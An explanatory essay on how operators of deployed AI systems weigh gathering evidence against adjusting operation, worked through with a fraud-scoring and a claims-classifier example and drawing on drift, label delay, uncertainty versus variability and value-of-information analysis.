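# When to gather more evidence about a deployed AI system and when to adjust its operation

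## The choice an operator faces

The operator of a deployed AI system repeatedly has to choose between gathering more evidence about how well the system is working and changing how it runs. Both take money and staff, and the operator usually has to decide before the facts that would settle the choice are available.

Suppose a bank uses a model to score card payments for fraud. The bank approves payments with low scores automatically, blocks those with high scores, and sends the rest to human analysts. One afternoon, the model's measured error rate rises above its level on any day of the past month. The team running the model doesn't yet know whether it is failing or the afternoon is just unusual. The team can wait for more confirmed cases, retrain the model on recent payments, send more payments to the analysts, or switch the model off and fall back on fixed rules.

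The operator is the person or body that decides how to use a deployed AI system, here the bank. The operator may also be the developer, but a bank that rents its model from a vendor may be unable to retrain it. *AI RMF Core* (2023), part of the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, notes that those in charge of one part of an AI system's life often cannot fully see or control the other parts. Gathering evidence means taking any step to learn about the system without meaning to change it. Adjusting operation means changing what the system does or may do, up to switching it off.

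### What the operator has to keep working

A fault may well lie outside the model. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) treats a deployed AI system as a working whole of data, software, tools, memory and human oversight. For the bank, that means the scoring model, the feed of payment records, the software that turns a score into a block, the permission to block without human approval, and the analysts. In the paper's example, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated repair procedure, a language model presents it as current, and a technician accepts it. The repair goes wrong although no single component seems to have failed, so an operator who tested only the model would find no fault.

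In engineering, reliability is the probability that a system does its intended job without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) uses the version from a 2022 standard by the international bodies ISO and IEC, which defines reliability as the ability to "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". This definition is a usable starting point, although Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues argue in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) that a single success rate hides too much about AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own.

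The definition is unusable until someone specifies what counts as a failure. Approving a fraud and blocking an honest customer are both failures, but their consequences are quite different, and if a screen combines them into one error rate, the team can't tell which has risen. Passing a doubtful payment to an analyst probably shouldn't count as a failure. Pan and colleagues class a system's behaviour as reliable when the system recognises that it lacks support for a conclusion and hands the case to a person.

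The operating envelope is the set of stated conditions (users, inputs, tools and surroundings) under which a reliability claim should hold. *Assurance of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (2021), a guide from Dstl, the British defence ministry's research laboratory, gives the example of a vehicle designed for American interstates, which nobody should expect to do well on British country roads. The guide also treats inputs from broken parts, such as pictures from a faulty camera, and inputs prepared by an attacker as part of normal operation. A fraud model's envelope should therefore cover incomplete payment records as well as clean ones. If the bank launched a student card at noon, the afternoon's errors may come from customers the reliability claim never covered, and the model may still be as reliable within the old envelope as it was in the morning.

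### Answers that arrive late

A label is the correct answer for a case, used to check the system's output. For a card payment the label is "fraud" or "genuine", and it usually comes from a dispute or an investigation. Label delay is the time between the output and the label. *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2022) gives the delays in one working system: about 1% of the fraudulent cards were blocked within an hour of the first fraud, and a large majority within a week to ten days. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Instance Incremental vs. Batch Learning* (2024) describes fraud as coming to light quickly, while most genuine payments get their label only after a fixed period has passed. Labels are delayed in other fields too, and *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) mentions diagnoses that depend on laboratory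 results and loan defaults that occur months after the decision.

This makes the rate on the team's screen hard to interpret. If the software divides the frauds the model missed by the payments labeled so far, the rate is too high, because frauds are labeled first. Dividing by all the payments the model approved that afternoon makes it too low, because most of the frauds haven't been reported yet. It is better to compare the number of missed frauds with the number at the same hour on earlier days, though this assumes that cardholders are reporting fraud as promptly as before.

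Some labels never become available. When the model blocks a payment, the block itself may prevent the bank from learning whether the payment was genuine. For a system that writes free text, there may be no agreed right answer to compare its output with. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and a literature review, lists the lack of good reference answers among the barriers to monitoring.

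### Drift, and bad data that resembles it

One explanation for what happened that afternoon is drift, a change over time in the inputs a system receives or in the relation between inputs and correct answers. In the holiday season more customers pay abroad, but a given foreign payment is no more likely to be fraudulent than it was in spring. Only the inputs have changed, which researchers call covariate shift or virtual drift. If thieves instead start making small supermarket purchases, a kind of payment that used to be safe no longer is. The relation between inputs and correct answers has changed, which *CaDrift* (2026), a paper on generating artificial data streams, lists as real concept drift. Researchers use these terms inconsistently. In the table of competing names in *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), "concept shift" means a changed relation in one place and any sudden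 change in another.

The difference matters for the choice because each kind of change shows up in different evidence. Changed inputs appear in the payment records the same day, but a changed relation may not. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out that a check without labels can detect only a change in the inputs. Thieves who imitate ordinary shopping well enough therefore go undetected until the disputes come in.

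Drift also differs in speed. Sudden drift replaces the old pattern at once; *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) gives the COVID-19 pandemic and new market regulations as causes. In gradual drift, the old and new patterns coexist while the new one's share of cases grows. *Learning under Concept Drift* (2010) warns that the first cases of the new pattern are easy to mistake for random noise. Incremental drift moves in small steps, and *Characterizing Concept Drift* (2015) gives changing card-fraud patterns as an example. Recurring drift brings back an old pattern, as the seasons do. After a sudden change, last month's labels immediately become much less useful. When an old pattern returns, older labels may be exactly what the bank needs, and a model from last December may suit this December better than one trained in the autumn.

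Corrupted data can look like drift even when nothing in the world has changed. Suppose a payment processor updates its software at noon and starts to send amounts in cents instead of euros. Every purchase now looks a hundred times larger, the scores jump, and a monitor that compares today's inputs with last month's raises a drift alarm. Labels can also go wrong, for instance when analysts misread a new instruction. Pan and colleagues list such broken data formats alongside drift among the technical failures of AI systems, but the remedies differ. Retraining on the bad records would train the model to treat cents as euros. Last month's model would receive the same bad amounts, so the bank has to repair the feed. A few freak payments are neither drift nor corruption. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) excludes one-off outliers from the definition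 of drift and adds that drift can be observed only indirectly, through samples. An afternoon's payments are therefore often not enough to tell whether drift has occurred.

### What the operator can do

The easiest evidence to gather is already on the bank's servers. An engineer who reads the logs for an hour or two may well find the processor's update and need no further evidence, though Rao and colleagues report that logs are often scattered over many machines and that monitoring can intrude on users' privacy. Software can also use the logs to estimate accuracy without labels, based on the model's own stated confidence. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) cautions that this estimate holds only while the stated confidence matches how often the model is right. If the relation between inputs and correct answers changes, the two no longer match, and the estimate is typically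 too high just when the operator most needs it.

Labelling a sample costs more. Instead of waiting for disputes, analysts pick some of the afternoon's payments at random and investigate them as far as they can without the cardholder's answer. In a targeted test, engineers choose or construct cases to check one suspicion. They might run last week's payments through today's system. If the scores differ from last week's, something inside the system has changed, whether or not customers' behaviour has. They can also let a second model score live payments without acting on them, which, according to the same paper on delayed ground truth, is standard practice among large payment processors before a new model takes over. An outside audit is the slowest and most expensive form. It requires a contract and access, so it can't help this afternoon, but it can show whether the bank's own measurements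 are reliable. All of these steps reduce uncertainty, which is the operator's lack of knowledge, but they don't reduce variability, which is the real difference between one case or afternoon and the next.

The forms of adjustment run roughly from the light to the drastic:

| Adjustment | In the fraud case | Cost, and how easily the bank can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Raising the confidence threshold | The model acts alone only on clearer scores | A longer queue for the analysts; one setting restores the old state |
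| Human review | Every payment of some kind, say those abroad, waits for an analyst | Staff time and slower payments; easy to end |
| Narrower permissions | The model may recommend a block but not carry it out | Later blocks, so some losses; easy to restore |
| Recalibration | Engineers correct the scores so that a stated 80% means fraud in about 80 of 100 such cases | Recent labels; the old scale stays on file |
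| Retraining | Engineers fit the model again on newer data | Labels, computing and fresh tests; may bring new faults |
| Rollback | An earlier version of the model returns | Quick if the bank kept that version; loses whatever the newer one had put right |
| Suspension | Fixed rules or people take over | The highest cost per day; simple to end on paper |

This order is approximate. A rollback can take minutes, while retraining takes weeks. Reversing a setting also doesn't reverse its effects. The bank can switch the model back on in the morning, but a customer whose card failed at a hotel desk has still lost the evening. With an agent that may delete files or move money, leaving it running can be the choice with irreversible effects. Suspension also needs preparation. Mondaq's *Implementing the NIST Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* reproduces NIST's request that organisations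 have mechanisms for disengaging or deactivating a system that departs from its intended use, and people who know that this is their job.

### Why the two responses compete

Gathering evidence can compete with daily operations for analysts' time. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (Deng, 2026) describes banks where the same analysts handle doubtful payments and audit payments that the model decided alone. On a busy afternoon, suspicious payments wait while an analyst audits a random sample of the model's decisions. The benefit of the audit comes later, when the labels arrive and the bank can judge whether to let the model decide more payments alone.

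While a bank waits for more evidence, a failing model keeps approving frauds that cost people money. Dstl observes that reducing exposure, meaning how widely and for how long a system runs, can make harm less likely. The best argument for adjusting first is that a restriction works even when nobody has diagnosed the fault. But restrictions also do harm. They hold up honest customers at the till, and if the rise in the error rate was noise, the delay achieved nothing.

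An adjustment can also make evidence out of date or stop the operator from collecting it. Test results apply to the configuration that produced them, so Pan and colleagues want the operator to retest the affected parts after any change of model, tool or workflow. If the bank retrains its model at five o'clock, the labels that arrive next week will describe the old model's decisions. The bank can still use them to test the new model on old payments if it kept the records. If the bank suspends the model instead, it will get no live record unless it keeps the model scoring in the background.

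So operators often gather evidence and adjust the system's operation together. Sending more payments to analysts limits the damage and also produces labels. But those labels come from doubtful payments, so the bank learns little from them about the payments the model approves with confidence, where an undetected change would do the most damage. Deng proposes also auditing a random sample of the automated payments, and keeping human review for every range of scores where the audits are too few or too old. The bank must also write down in advance how much it thinks the error rate may have changed since those audits, which is a judgement it cannot derive from today's scores.

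Pan and colleagues recommend a response that grows with the severity of the risk, from extra logging, to a pause or a request for human confirmation, to isolating the system. Extra logging gathers evidence and the other steps adjust operation, so one plan can include both. Someone has to write the plan before an incident and specify which monitor reading triggers each step. At the NIST workshops, Rao and colleagues recorded a participant's complaint that it was unclear what the plan is once a monitor has found an anomaly.

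## Variability and uncertainty

An operator may be unable to predict a system's errors because they don't know its error rate, in which case more labels will help. But they may also know the rate well and have a system that does much worse on some cases than on others, and more labels won't make the hard cases easier. Whether to gather more evidence or adjust the system's operation depends a good deal on which of these is true.

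Uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that evidence can reduce, and engineers often call it "epistemic". Variability means the real differences between cases, places or times that remain however much anyone knows. Engineers often call it "aleatory", a term that also covers plain chance. For example, even if a system had the same 2% chance of error on every case, nobody could predict which cases would go wrong.

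### How risk analysts came to separate them

Much of the thinking about variability and uncertainty comes from the study of pollution. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), a review of how the US Environmental Protection Agency assesses health risks, illustrates the difference with the distance to the moon. The distance was uncertain for a long time because nobody could measure it precisely. It is also variable, ranging from 221,460 to 252,710 miles, because the orbit is an ellipse. An astronomer with a few scattered measurements might have blamed the instruments for differences that the orbit caused, or decided that the moon moved at random. The Council thinks the mistake that matters most for health risks is the equivalent of treating the result of a few measurements as the one true distance. An operator makes this mistake by labeling 200 cases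 at one hospital and reporting the result as the system's error rate everywhere.

*Uncertainty and Variability*, a chapter of a 2009 National Academies report, gives an example of each. It is uncertain whether a chemical that causes cancer in rodents also causes it in people, and research may settle the question. Susceptibility varies between children and adults. Research can measure that difference but can't remove it, so a regulator has to decide whom a limit should protect.

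Most real risks are both uncertain and variable, and the 1994 report by the National Academies explains what each means for the official making a decision. When a risk is uncertain, the official must judge how likely it is that the estimate is too high or too low for everyone. When a risk varies from person to person, the official can be sure that some people face more than the estimate and others less.

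The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) uses a detector that sometimes gives false alarms to show how the distinction between uncertainty and variability affects what to do. If a decision is hard because nobody knows the false-alarm rate, it makes sense to gather evidence first by testing the detector, provided there is time and the test isn't too expensive. Even with a well-tested detector, chance determines whether a false alarm occurs on a given night, and the main remedy for that is to adjust operation by using a more reliable detector or adding a second, independent one. The report adds that evidence doesn't always make people more certain, because it can expose a source of error that nobody had considered. For instance, an audit of an AI system might reveal that the labels are wrong.

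Separating variability from uncertainty takes work, and not every decision needs it. In *Uncertainties in risk analysis*, Paté-Cornell (1996) described six levels of sophistication in treating uncertainty and discussed when a full two-tier analysis is justified.

### The claims classifier in two versions

Suppose an insurer uses an AI system to accept or reject 10,000 claims a month. Each wrong decision costs the insurer $50. Human review costs $2 a claim, and we assume for simplicity that it catches every error. If the system decides alone, the expected cost per claim is $50 times the error rate, so review is cheaper when the error rate is above 4%.

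In version A, all claims have the same error rate, but the insurer doesn't know what it is. The insurer assigns a probability of 0.7 to a rate of 2% and 0.3 to a rate of 8%. In version B, the insurer knows that the rate is 2% for 70% of claims and 8% for the other 30%, say those with handwritten forms. The average rate is 3.8% in both versions.

| | Version A (uncertainty) | Version B (variability) |
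|---|---|---|
| Automate every claim | $1.90 per claim | $1.90 per claim |
| Review every claim | $2.00 per claim | $2.00 per claim |
| Best improvement | Learn the rate first, then choose: $1.30 | Review only the harder kind: $1.30 |
| Errors in a month if the system decides alone | About 200 or about 800 | About 380 |

Without further knowledge, the insurer in version A should automate, because the expected cost of $1.90 a claim is less than the $2 cost of review. If it could learn the error rate first, it would automate at 2%, for $1 a claim, and review everything at 8%, for $2. The expected cost would then be 0.7 × $1 + 0.3 × $2 = $1.30 a claim. The evidence is valuable only because it may change the insurer's decision. With probability 0.7, the insurer learns that the rate is 2% and automates as planned. With probability 0.3, it learns that the rate is 8% and pays $2 a claim for reviews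 instead of $4 for errors, which accounts for the entire expected saving of 60 cents a claim.

In version B, an audit of the average rate is worth nothing, because the insurer already knows the average and no result could change its plan. Sending the 3,000 handwritten claims to reviewers costs $6,000 a month, and errors on the other 7,000 cost $7,000, for a total of $13,000, or $1.30 a claim. In both versions the insurer saves $6,000 a month, by gathering evidence in version A and by reviewing only the handwritten claims in version B.

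Each remedy fails in the other version. If the insurer in version A reviews 30% of its claims, it can't pick out worse ones, because they all have the same rate. It pays $2 for each claim it reviews and expects to pay $1.90 for each of the rest. The average is $1.93 a claim, compared with $1.90 if it automates everything.

The National Research Council lists four ways to deal with variability: ignore it, split the population into groups, use the average, or plan for the extreme. For the insurer in version B, ignoring the differences and using the average both mean automating everything, at $1.90. Planning for the extreme means treating every claim as a hard one and reviewing them all, at $2. Splitting the claims is much cheaper because the groups are easy to tell apart. The Council also warns that an average may describe nothing that exists, as when men and women respond very differently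 to a chemical and a rule suits a person halfway between. Likewise, no claim in version B has the average error rate of 3.8%. The average also doesn't show that automating everything would put 240 of the 380 expected errors on the 30% of customers who filled in their forms by hand.

Engineers often average over the aleatory part first and then calculate the value of learning the epistemic part, as *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support* (Straub, Betz and colleagues, 2025) proposes. For a levee, the highest future water level is aleatory, while the height of water the levee can withstand is epistemic. The long-run pattern of floods is also epistemic to the extent that the engineers have estimated it from limited data. In version A, averaging over which particular claims go wrong gives $50 times the rate, so only the rate is left to investigate.

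Calculating the cost from the average number of errors is safe if the cost rises in proportion to the errors. But suppose a regulator would suspend the insurer's licence after any month with more than 500 errors, which could close the business. If the insurer automates everything, both versions have the same expected number of errors, but version A carries a 30% risk of suspension. Version B carries almost no risk because its count will stay close to 380.

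### Version B needs a signal for every case

The saving in version B depends on knowing which kind each claim is before deciding how to handle it. This is also information, and the insurer needs it for every claim, so it has to sort 10,000 claims this month and another 10,000 next month. In version A, a single audit can settle the rate for all 10,000 claims, and for later months too as long as the rate doesn't change.

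Sorting costs almost nothing if the submission form records whether the customer wrote by hand. If the insurer needs a second model to recognise the harder claims, that model may make mistakes. Suppose it classifies 80% of each kind correctly. It then flags 38% of all claims, and about 63% of those are actually hard. The flagged claims have an average error rate of 5.8%, so they are worth reviewing. The rest have an average error rate of 2.6% and can go through automatically. Averaged over all claims, reviews cost 76 cents a claim and the remaining errors cost 80 cents, for a total of $1.56. This saves 34 of the 60 cents that perfect sorting would save, so the insurer shouldn't pay more than 34 cents a claim for the second model. If that model were right less than about 54% of the time, even the flagged claims would have an error rate below 4%, and the insurer should ignore the flag.

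Without a usable signal, the insurer has to choose one rule for all claims. *Robust Processing and Learning* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for wireless systems, describes adjusting to a signal as adaptivity and keeping one rule for all conditions as robustness. A driver in fog can measure the visibility and adjust the lights, or drive slowly however thick the fog is. Adjusting requires up-to-date readings all the way, so a driver without them has to drive slowly. Reviewing every claim is like driving slowly, and it costs the insurer slightly more than letting the system decide alone.

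The signal also has to keep identifying the same kind of case. If customers begin to photograph their handwritten forms and upload them as typed documents, the insurer's flag will miss those forms. The average error rate may still be 3.8%, but the insurer will no longer know where the errors are.

### What error counts can show

The insurer in either version expects 3.8% errors, so it needs some way to tell the two apart from data. The law of total variance helps. It says that the variance of an outcome, a measure of its spread, is the average variance within groups plus the variance of the group averages. For a single claim, count an error as 1 and a correct decision as 0, and let *p* be the error rate that applies to the claim. Then:

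Variance = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p* = 0.0358 + 0.000756 = 0.036556

The result is the same in both versions, so the insurer can't tell from one labelled claim which version it is in. The versions differ once the insurer adds up errors over many claims. In version B, hard and easy claims arrive mixed together, and their differences largely cancel out. Both terms grow in proportion to the number of claims, so the variance of the month's total is 358 + 7.6, or about 366. The standard deviation, the typical distance from the average, is about 19 errors. In version A, all 10,000 claims share one unknown rate, so if it is high for one claim, it is high for all. The second term then grows with the square of the number of claims, so the variance is 358 + 75,600 and the standard deviation is about 276 errors.

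That larger figure describes the insurer's forecast before it has any labels. It doesn't mean that the count will vary by hundreds from month to month. If the true rate is 2%, there will be about 200 errors each month, give or take 14. One month of complete labels would be enough to establish the true rate, whereas in version B the insurer would learn nothing new from a count of 380.

To see whether error rates differ between places, the insurer can check for overdispersion, which means that error counts spread more widely than chance allows. Suppose ten offices each handle 1,000 claims a month and record these error counts: 31, 44, 36, 40, 29, 47, 38, 35, 42 and 38. If all ten share the same 3.8% error rate, chance alone gives each count a standard deviation of about 6 around an average of 38. The insurer can test this formally by squaring each office's difference from 38, dividing by the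 variance expected from chance (36.6), and adding the ten results. If only chance is at work, the sum should be around 9, one less than the number of offices, and it exceeds 16.9 only about one time in twenty. Here it is 7.7, so these counts are no reason to treat the offices differently, such as by praising the one with 29 errors or investigating the one with 47.

Now suppose that three offices receive all the handwritten claims. Those three will have about 80 errors each, and the other seven about 20 each. The sum is then about 207, far more than chance would explain, so the insurer can send those three offices' claims to reviewers.

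The check works only if the groups differ in something that affects the error rate. If 30% of the claims at every office are handwritten, every office will have about 38 errors, and comparing offices won't reveal the difference between handwritten and other claims. To find it, the insurer would have to group the claims by type of form. The check also shows no excess spread in version A, because the error rate there is the same in every office, whether high or low. A result that looks like chance therefore doesn't show that the error rate is low, or even that the insurer knows what it is.

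Excess spread doesn't identify its cause either. An office may have harder claims, stricter staff who label more decisions as wrong, or a broken scanner. It may also investigate complaints more slowly than the others, so its count looks low only because labels are missing. If the insurer compares weeks instead of offices, the spread may come from an error rate that changed over time.

Labeling more randomly chosen claims reduces uncertainty about the average rate but not the variability between claims, such as the 6-point gap between handwritten and typed ones. The estimate of the average is typically off by about 1.9 percentage points with 100 claims and about 0.2 with 10,000. If the offices differ and the insurer takes all 10,000 labels from one of them, it will know that office's rate very precisely but could still be badly wrong about the others. Statistical software that treats those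 claims as a random sample of the whole business will report a margin of error that is much too small.

### The dispute over the distinction

Some critics think the line between the two is the analyst's own doing. The National Academies' *Treatment of Uncertainty* is a review panel's response to a committee of earthquake specialists who wanted every hazard study to keep aleatory and epistemic uncertainty separate. One analyst may model earthquakes in the eastern United States as striking at random across a region. Another may model the same region as an unknown number of faults, each with an unknown position and state of stress. Both will estimate roughly the same average hazard, but the second model makes far more of the doubt epistemic. The panel concluded that the classification is ambiguous unless one accepts that all uncertainty is fundamentally lack of knowledge. Der Kiureghian and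 Ditlevsen brought the same objection to structural engineers in 2009, in *Aleatory or Epistemic? Does It Matter?*

The objection also applies to the claims classifier, because how many of its 380 errors someone attributes to luck depends on what they know. An insurer that has never compared handwritten and typed forms would say that each claim has a 3.8% chance of going wrong and that luck determines which ones do. An insurer that has compared them would call part of that luck variability. An engineer who checked every scan for smudged digits might predict many of the individual errors and would not call those luck.

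It is therefore hard to accept the usual description of aleatory uncertainty as objective and independent of what the analyst knows. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) includes this description in a comparison. The paper's own review, which drew on a collection of about 370 publications, found that fields use the terms differently, and Kutej and Rass think this can lead people to underestimate what they don't know. They also distinguish ignorance, where people can't even list the possible outcomes. Neither version of the classifier accounts for a fraudster who discovers a phrase that makes the system accept any claim.

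Separating the two can also make results harder to read. *On the separation of aleatory and epistemic uncertainties in probabilistic assessments* (2016) examines a common method that simulates them in two nested stages. For version A, the outer stage would draw a possible error rate, and the inner stage would simulate many months of claims at that rate. The paper warns that readers may misunderstand the resulting upper and lower bounds. The distance between the bounds depends on what the analyst put in the outer stage, so a narrow range may mean only that the analyst treated most of the uncertainty as chance.

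Machine learning researchers often try to calculate the two kinds of uncertainty separately for a single answer, which is especially difficult with language models. Suppose a customer asks a booking assistant to cancel "my flight on Friday" and has two flights that day. More training wouldn't help the model determine which one the customer means, so by the usual definition the uncertainty is aleatory. But the assistant can remove it by asking. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents*, argue that popular definitions of the two kinds contradict each other and lose their meaning when a model can interact with its user. Running the same request several times and comparing the answers doesn't solve the problem, because a model that has learned a wrong rule may give the same wrong answer every time. Wang and colleagues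 accept the two categories but say the boundary isn't strict, since better information may be available to some people but not others.

These criticisms count against the idea that each doubt has a fixed type. They matter much less for the practical use of the distinction, which only requires the operator to ask what it could learn before acting and whether the answer could change what it does. In the earthquake panel's example, a sensible person should accept the same bet on a coin before the toss and after it, while the coin is still covered, although the doubt has changed from aleatory to epistemic. The change would matter a great deal if the person could pay to look at the coin before betting.

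Whether to treat an unknown as chance or as something to investigate depends on the operator and the time available. When a customer presents a card, the payment is already either honest or fraudulent, but the bank has to respond within moments and can't find out which, so it may as well treat the outcome as chance. When the bank decides next month whether to retrain the model, most of the labels will have arrived, and it can use the same payments as evidence. A bank that rents its model may also have to treat something as chance that the vendor could investigate.

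The National Academies panel reached a similar position. It would base the decision on the average hazard alone if the estimate of that average is unlikely to change during a project. If new knowledge may change the estimate, the decision should allow for that, particularly where a later correction is expensive, such as strengthening a finished building. The insurer may face the same problem with its staff if it could dismiss its reviewers now but would need half a year to replace them. In version A, there is a 30% chance that it would want them back as soon as the labels arrived, so it has a reason to keep them even though automating everything looks cheaper today. In version B, the labels won't change the estimate, and the insurer can keep enough reviewers for 3,000 claims a month.

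## What decision analysis says evidence is worth

In version A of the claims classifier, the insurer would save 60 cents a claim if it knew the error rate before choosing between automation and review. It can only estimate that rate by paying people to label a sample of claims, and the sample may indicate the wrong rate. So before paying for a sample, the insurer needs to know how much such imperfect evidence is worth.

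*Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (Raiffa and Schlaifer, 1961) set out the standard method for analysing a choice when the person choosing can run an experiment first. Ronald Howard developed the idea as "information value theory" in 1966, and a 1970 textbook by Benjamin and Cornell brought it to civil engineers. The analysis needs lists of the options, the possible states of the world, and the possible experiments with their results. It also needs a cost for every combination and a probability for every state and result. For the insurer, the options are to automate every claim or review every claim. The possible states are an error rate of 2%, with probability 0.7, and one of 8%, with probability 0.3. The experiment is an audit of past claims.

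Raiffa and Schlaifer called finding the best of all possible courses of action a hopeless task. The calculation only compares a few reasonable contenders that someone has already picked by intuition. If an operator leaves rollback off the list, the calculation won't identify it, even if it was the best response.

### The calculation before and after a result

In a prior analysis, the insurer uses only what it knows today to work out the expected cost of each option, and picks the option with the lowest. In a posterior analysis, it does the same after seeing a result, using Bayes' theorem to revise the probabilities. A pre-posterior analysis takes place before anyone collects the evidence. For each possible result, the insurer works out what it would then do and what that would cost, and it averages these costs, weighted by each result's probability.

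Let *C*(*a*, *p*) be the cost per claim of option *a* when the error rate is *p*. Let *x* be the result of the audit, and let E stand for an average weighted by probability. Then:

Prior cost = min over *a* of E[*C*(*a*, *p*)]

Posterior cost after result *x* = min over *a* of E[*C*(*a*, *p*) given *x*]

Pre-posterior cost = E over *x* of the posterior cost

Value of imperfect information = prior cost − pre-posterior cost

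Value of perfect information = prior cost − E[min over *a* of *C*(*a*, *p*)]

The last line differs from the first only in the order of averaging and choosing. Without evidence, the insurer averages each option's cost over the possible error rates, then picks one option for all of them. With perfect information, it picks the cheapest option for each rate, then averages the costs. In version A, the prior cost is $1.90 a claim and the cost with perfect information is $1.30, so an audit of the error rate can be worth at most 60 cents a claim, or $6,000 a month.

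### An audit of 100 claims

Suppose the insurer picks 100 of last month's claims at random and has its staff work out the right decision for each. The odds that the error rate is 8% rather than 2% start at 3 to 7, a probability of 30%. Errors are four times as common at the higher rate, so each error found multiplies those odds by four, while each correct decision multiplies them by about 0.94. With 4 errors, the probability of the higher rate falls to about 20%, and with 5 it rises to about 52%.

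The expected cost of automating a claim is $1 plus $3 times the probability that the error rate is 8% rather than 2%. Review costs $2 per claim, so review is cheaper when that probability exceeds one third. The insurer should therefore automate if the staff find 4 errors or fewer and review if they find 5 or more. The probability that they find 5 or more is 0.05 if the rate is 2% and 0.91 if it is 8%.

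| True error rate | Errors found | Probability | What the insurer does | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0 to 4 | 0.664 | Automates, rightly | $1 |
| 2% | 5 or more | 0.036 | Reviews needlessly | $2 |
| 8% | 5 or more | 0.273 | Reviews, rightly | $2 |
| 8% | 0 to 4 | 0.027 | Automates by mistake | $4 |

Weighting each cost by its probability gives an expected cost of about $1.39 a claim with the audit, compared with $1.90 without it. Before subtracting its own cost, the audit is worth about $5,100 for the coming month alone, or 85% of what perfect information would be worth. The same labels will save money in later months too if the rate stays the same, but they lose their value if conditions change.

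The switching point of 5 errors comes from the costs. A conventional significance test would have put it higher. At a true error rate of 2%, the probability of 5 or more errors is 0.0508, just above the customary limit of 0.05, so a statistician following the custom wouldn't reject the 2% rate after 5 errors, and the insurer would go on automating. Automating would then have an expected cost of $2.56 a claim, while review costs $2. Raiffa and Schlaifer complained that most statisticians relied on such customary limits out of superstition and gave little real weight to the consequences.

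The same calculation works for audits of other sizes:

| Labelled claims | Errors that trigger review | Value for one month |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $340 |
| 10 | 1 or more | $2,110 |
| 25 | 2 or more | $3,010 |
| 50 | 3 or more | $4,100 |
| 100 | 5 or more | $5,100 |
| 200 | 9 or more | $5,750 |
| Perfect information | – | $6,000 |

A single label is worth $340, because the choice between automation and review is so close that finding one error would change it, and the choice affects 10,000 claims. The second hundred labels add only about $650, but the insurer should still buy them if they cost $2 each. If each label needs a specialist and costs $10, auditing 100 claims is better than auditing 50 or 200.

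The first label may be worth nothing. If the insurer were 95% sure of the lower rate, one error would raise the probability of the higher rate only to about 17%, and the insurer would still automate. Two labels would have a small value, because errors on both would change its decision. An operator who finds a tiny monitoring trial useless may therefore be wrong to conclude that the full-sized programme would be useless too.

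Few operators will do this arithmetic for every test. *Information Gathering as a Strategy*, a set of MIT teaching slides by the engineer de Neufville, advises scepticism about detailed calculations because so many of their inputs are assumptions. De Neufville suggests calculating the value of perfect information, which is easy, and rejecting any test that costs more than half of it. In his example, someone is deciding whether to wear a raincoat when the chance of rain is 40%. On his scale of comfort, a perfect forecast is worth 3.6 points and a forecast that is right 70% of the time is worth only about 0.7, so a limit of half is generous. The same rule is too strict for the insurer, who would have a limit of $3,000 and turn down a $4,000 audit that is worth $5,100. The value of perfect information is a safe upper limit on what to spend on a test, but the right fraction of it depends on how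 good the test is.

Larger stakes don't always make an audit more valuable. The regulator in the previous section would suspend the insurer's licence after a month with more than 500 errors. Suppose a suspension costs $1 million. Without more evidence, the insurer would then review every claim. Perfect information is worth $7,000 a month, because it has a 70% chance of letting the insurer automate and save $10,000. But the value of the 100-claim audit drops from $5,100 to about $2,100. The insurer must be about 99% sure that the error rate is the lower one, 2%, before automating. Only an audit with 0 or 1 errors would make it that sure, and even when the rate is 2%, that happens only about 40% of the time. When the possible loss is very large, the insurer is better off auditing a much larger sample or not auditing at all.

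These figures give every dollar equal weight, but an insurer that fears ruin may not. For such a decision maker, *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes the expected increase in utility from the buying price, the most the person should pay for the information. The buying price is more practical for someone deciding whether to accept an auditor's quotation.

### Evidence that can't change the choice

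Evidence that couldn't change the operator's choice is worth nothing, however much it reduces uncertainty. Suppose review cost $4.50 a claim. Automation would then be cheaper even at an error rate of 8%, where it costs $4. The insurer would still learn a good deal from the audit. Finding five or more errors (probability 0.31) would raise its estimate of the expected cost of automation to $3.65 a claim, and finding fewer (probability 0.69) would lower it to $1.12. But the insurer would automate either way, so its expected cost would be the weighted average of the two estimates, $1.90, the same as before the audit.

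This holds for any evidence, because the estimates after each possible result must average out to the estimate before it. Otherwise, the insurer could predict which way the audit would move its estimate, and should have moved it already. So if the insurer will choose the same option whatever the audit shows, the audit doesn't change its expected cost, except by adding the price of the labels.

If at least one possible result would change the choice, the insurer gains. After that result, it switches to an option cheaper than the old one, and after every other result it pays what it would have paid anyway. The lecture notes *Sequential Decisions* give this as a basic theorem: it is strictly better to postpone a decision if waiting brings free evidence that might change it. An operator can seldom rely on the theorem directly. Evidence about a deployed system is rarely free, because the system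 keeps making decisions, and mistakes, while the operator waits.

The size of an uncertainty is therefore a poor guide to the value of reducing it. Straub and colleagues compare three protective structures costing €13, €15 and €17 million, where the middle one has the lowest total of building cost and expected damage. The cost of a failure is very uncertain, with a standard deviation a third as large as the average. Yet learning it exactly would be worth only about €2,000, because hardly any plausible figure would change the choice. Learning the strength of the most expensive structure would be worth nothing, but learning the exact strength of the cheapest would be worth €459,000, because it might turn out to be strong enough to build instead of the middle one.

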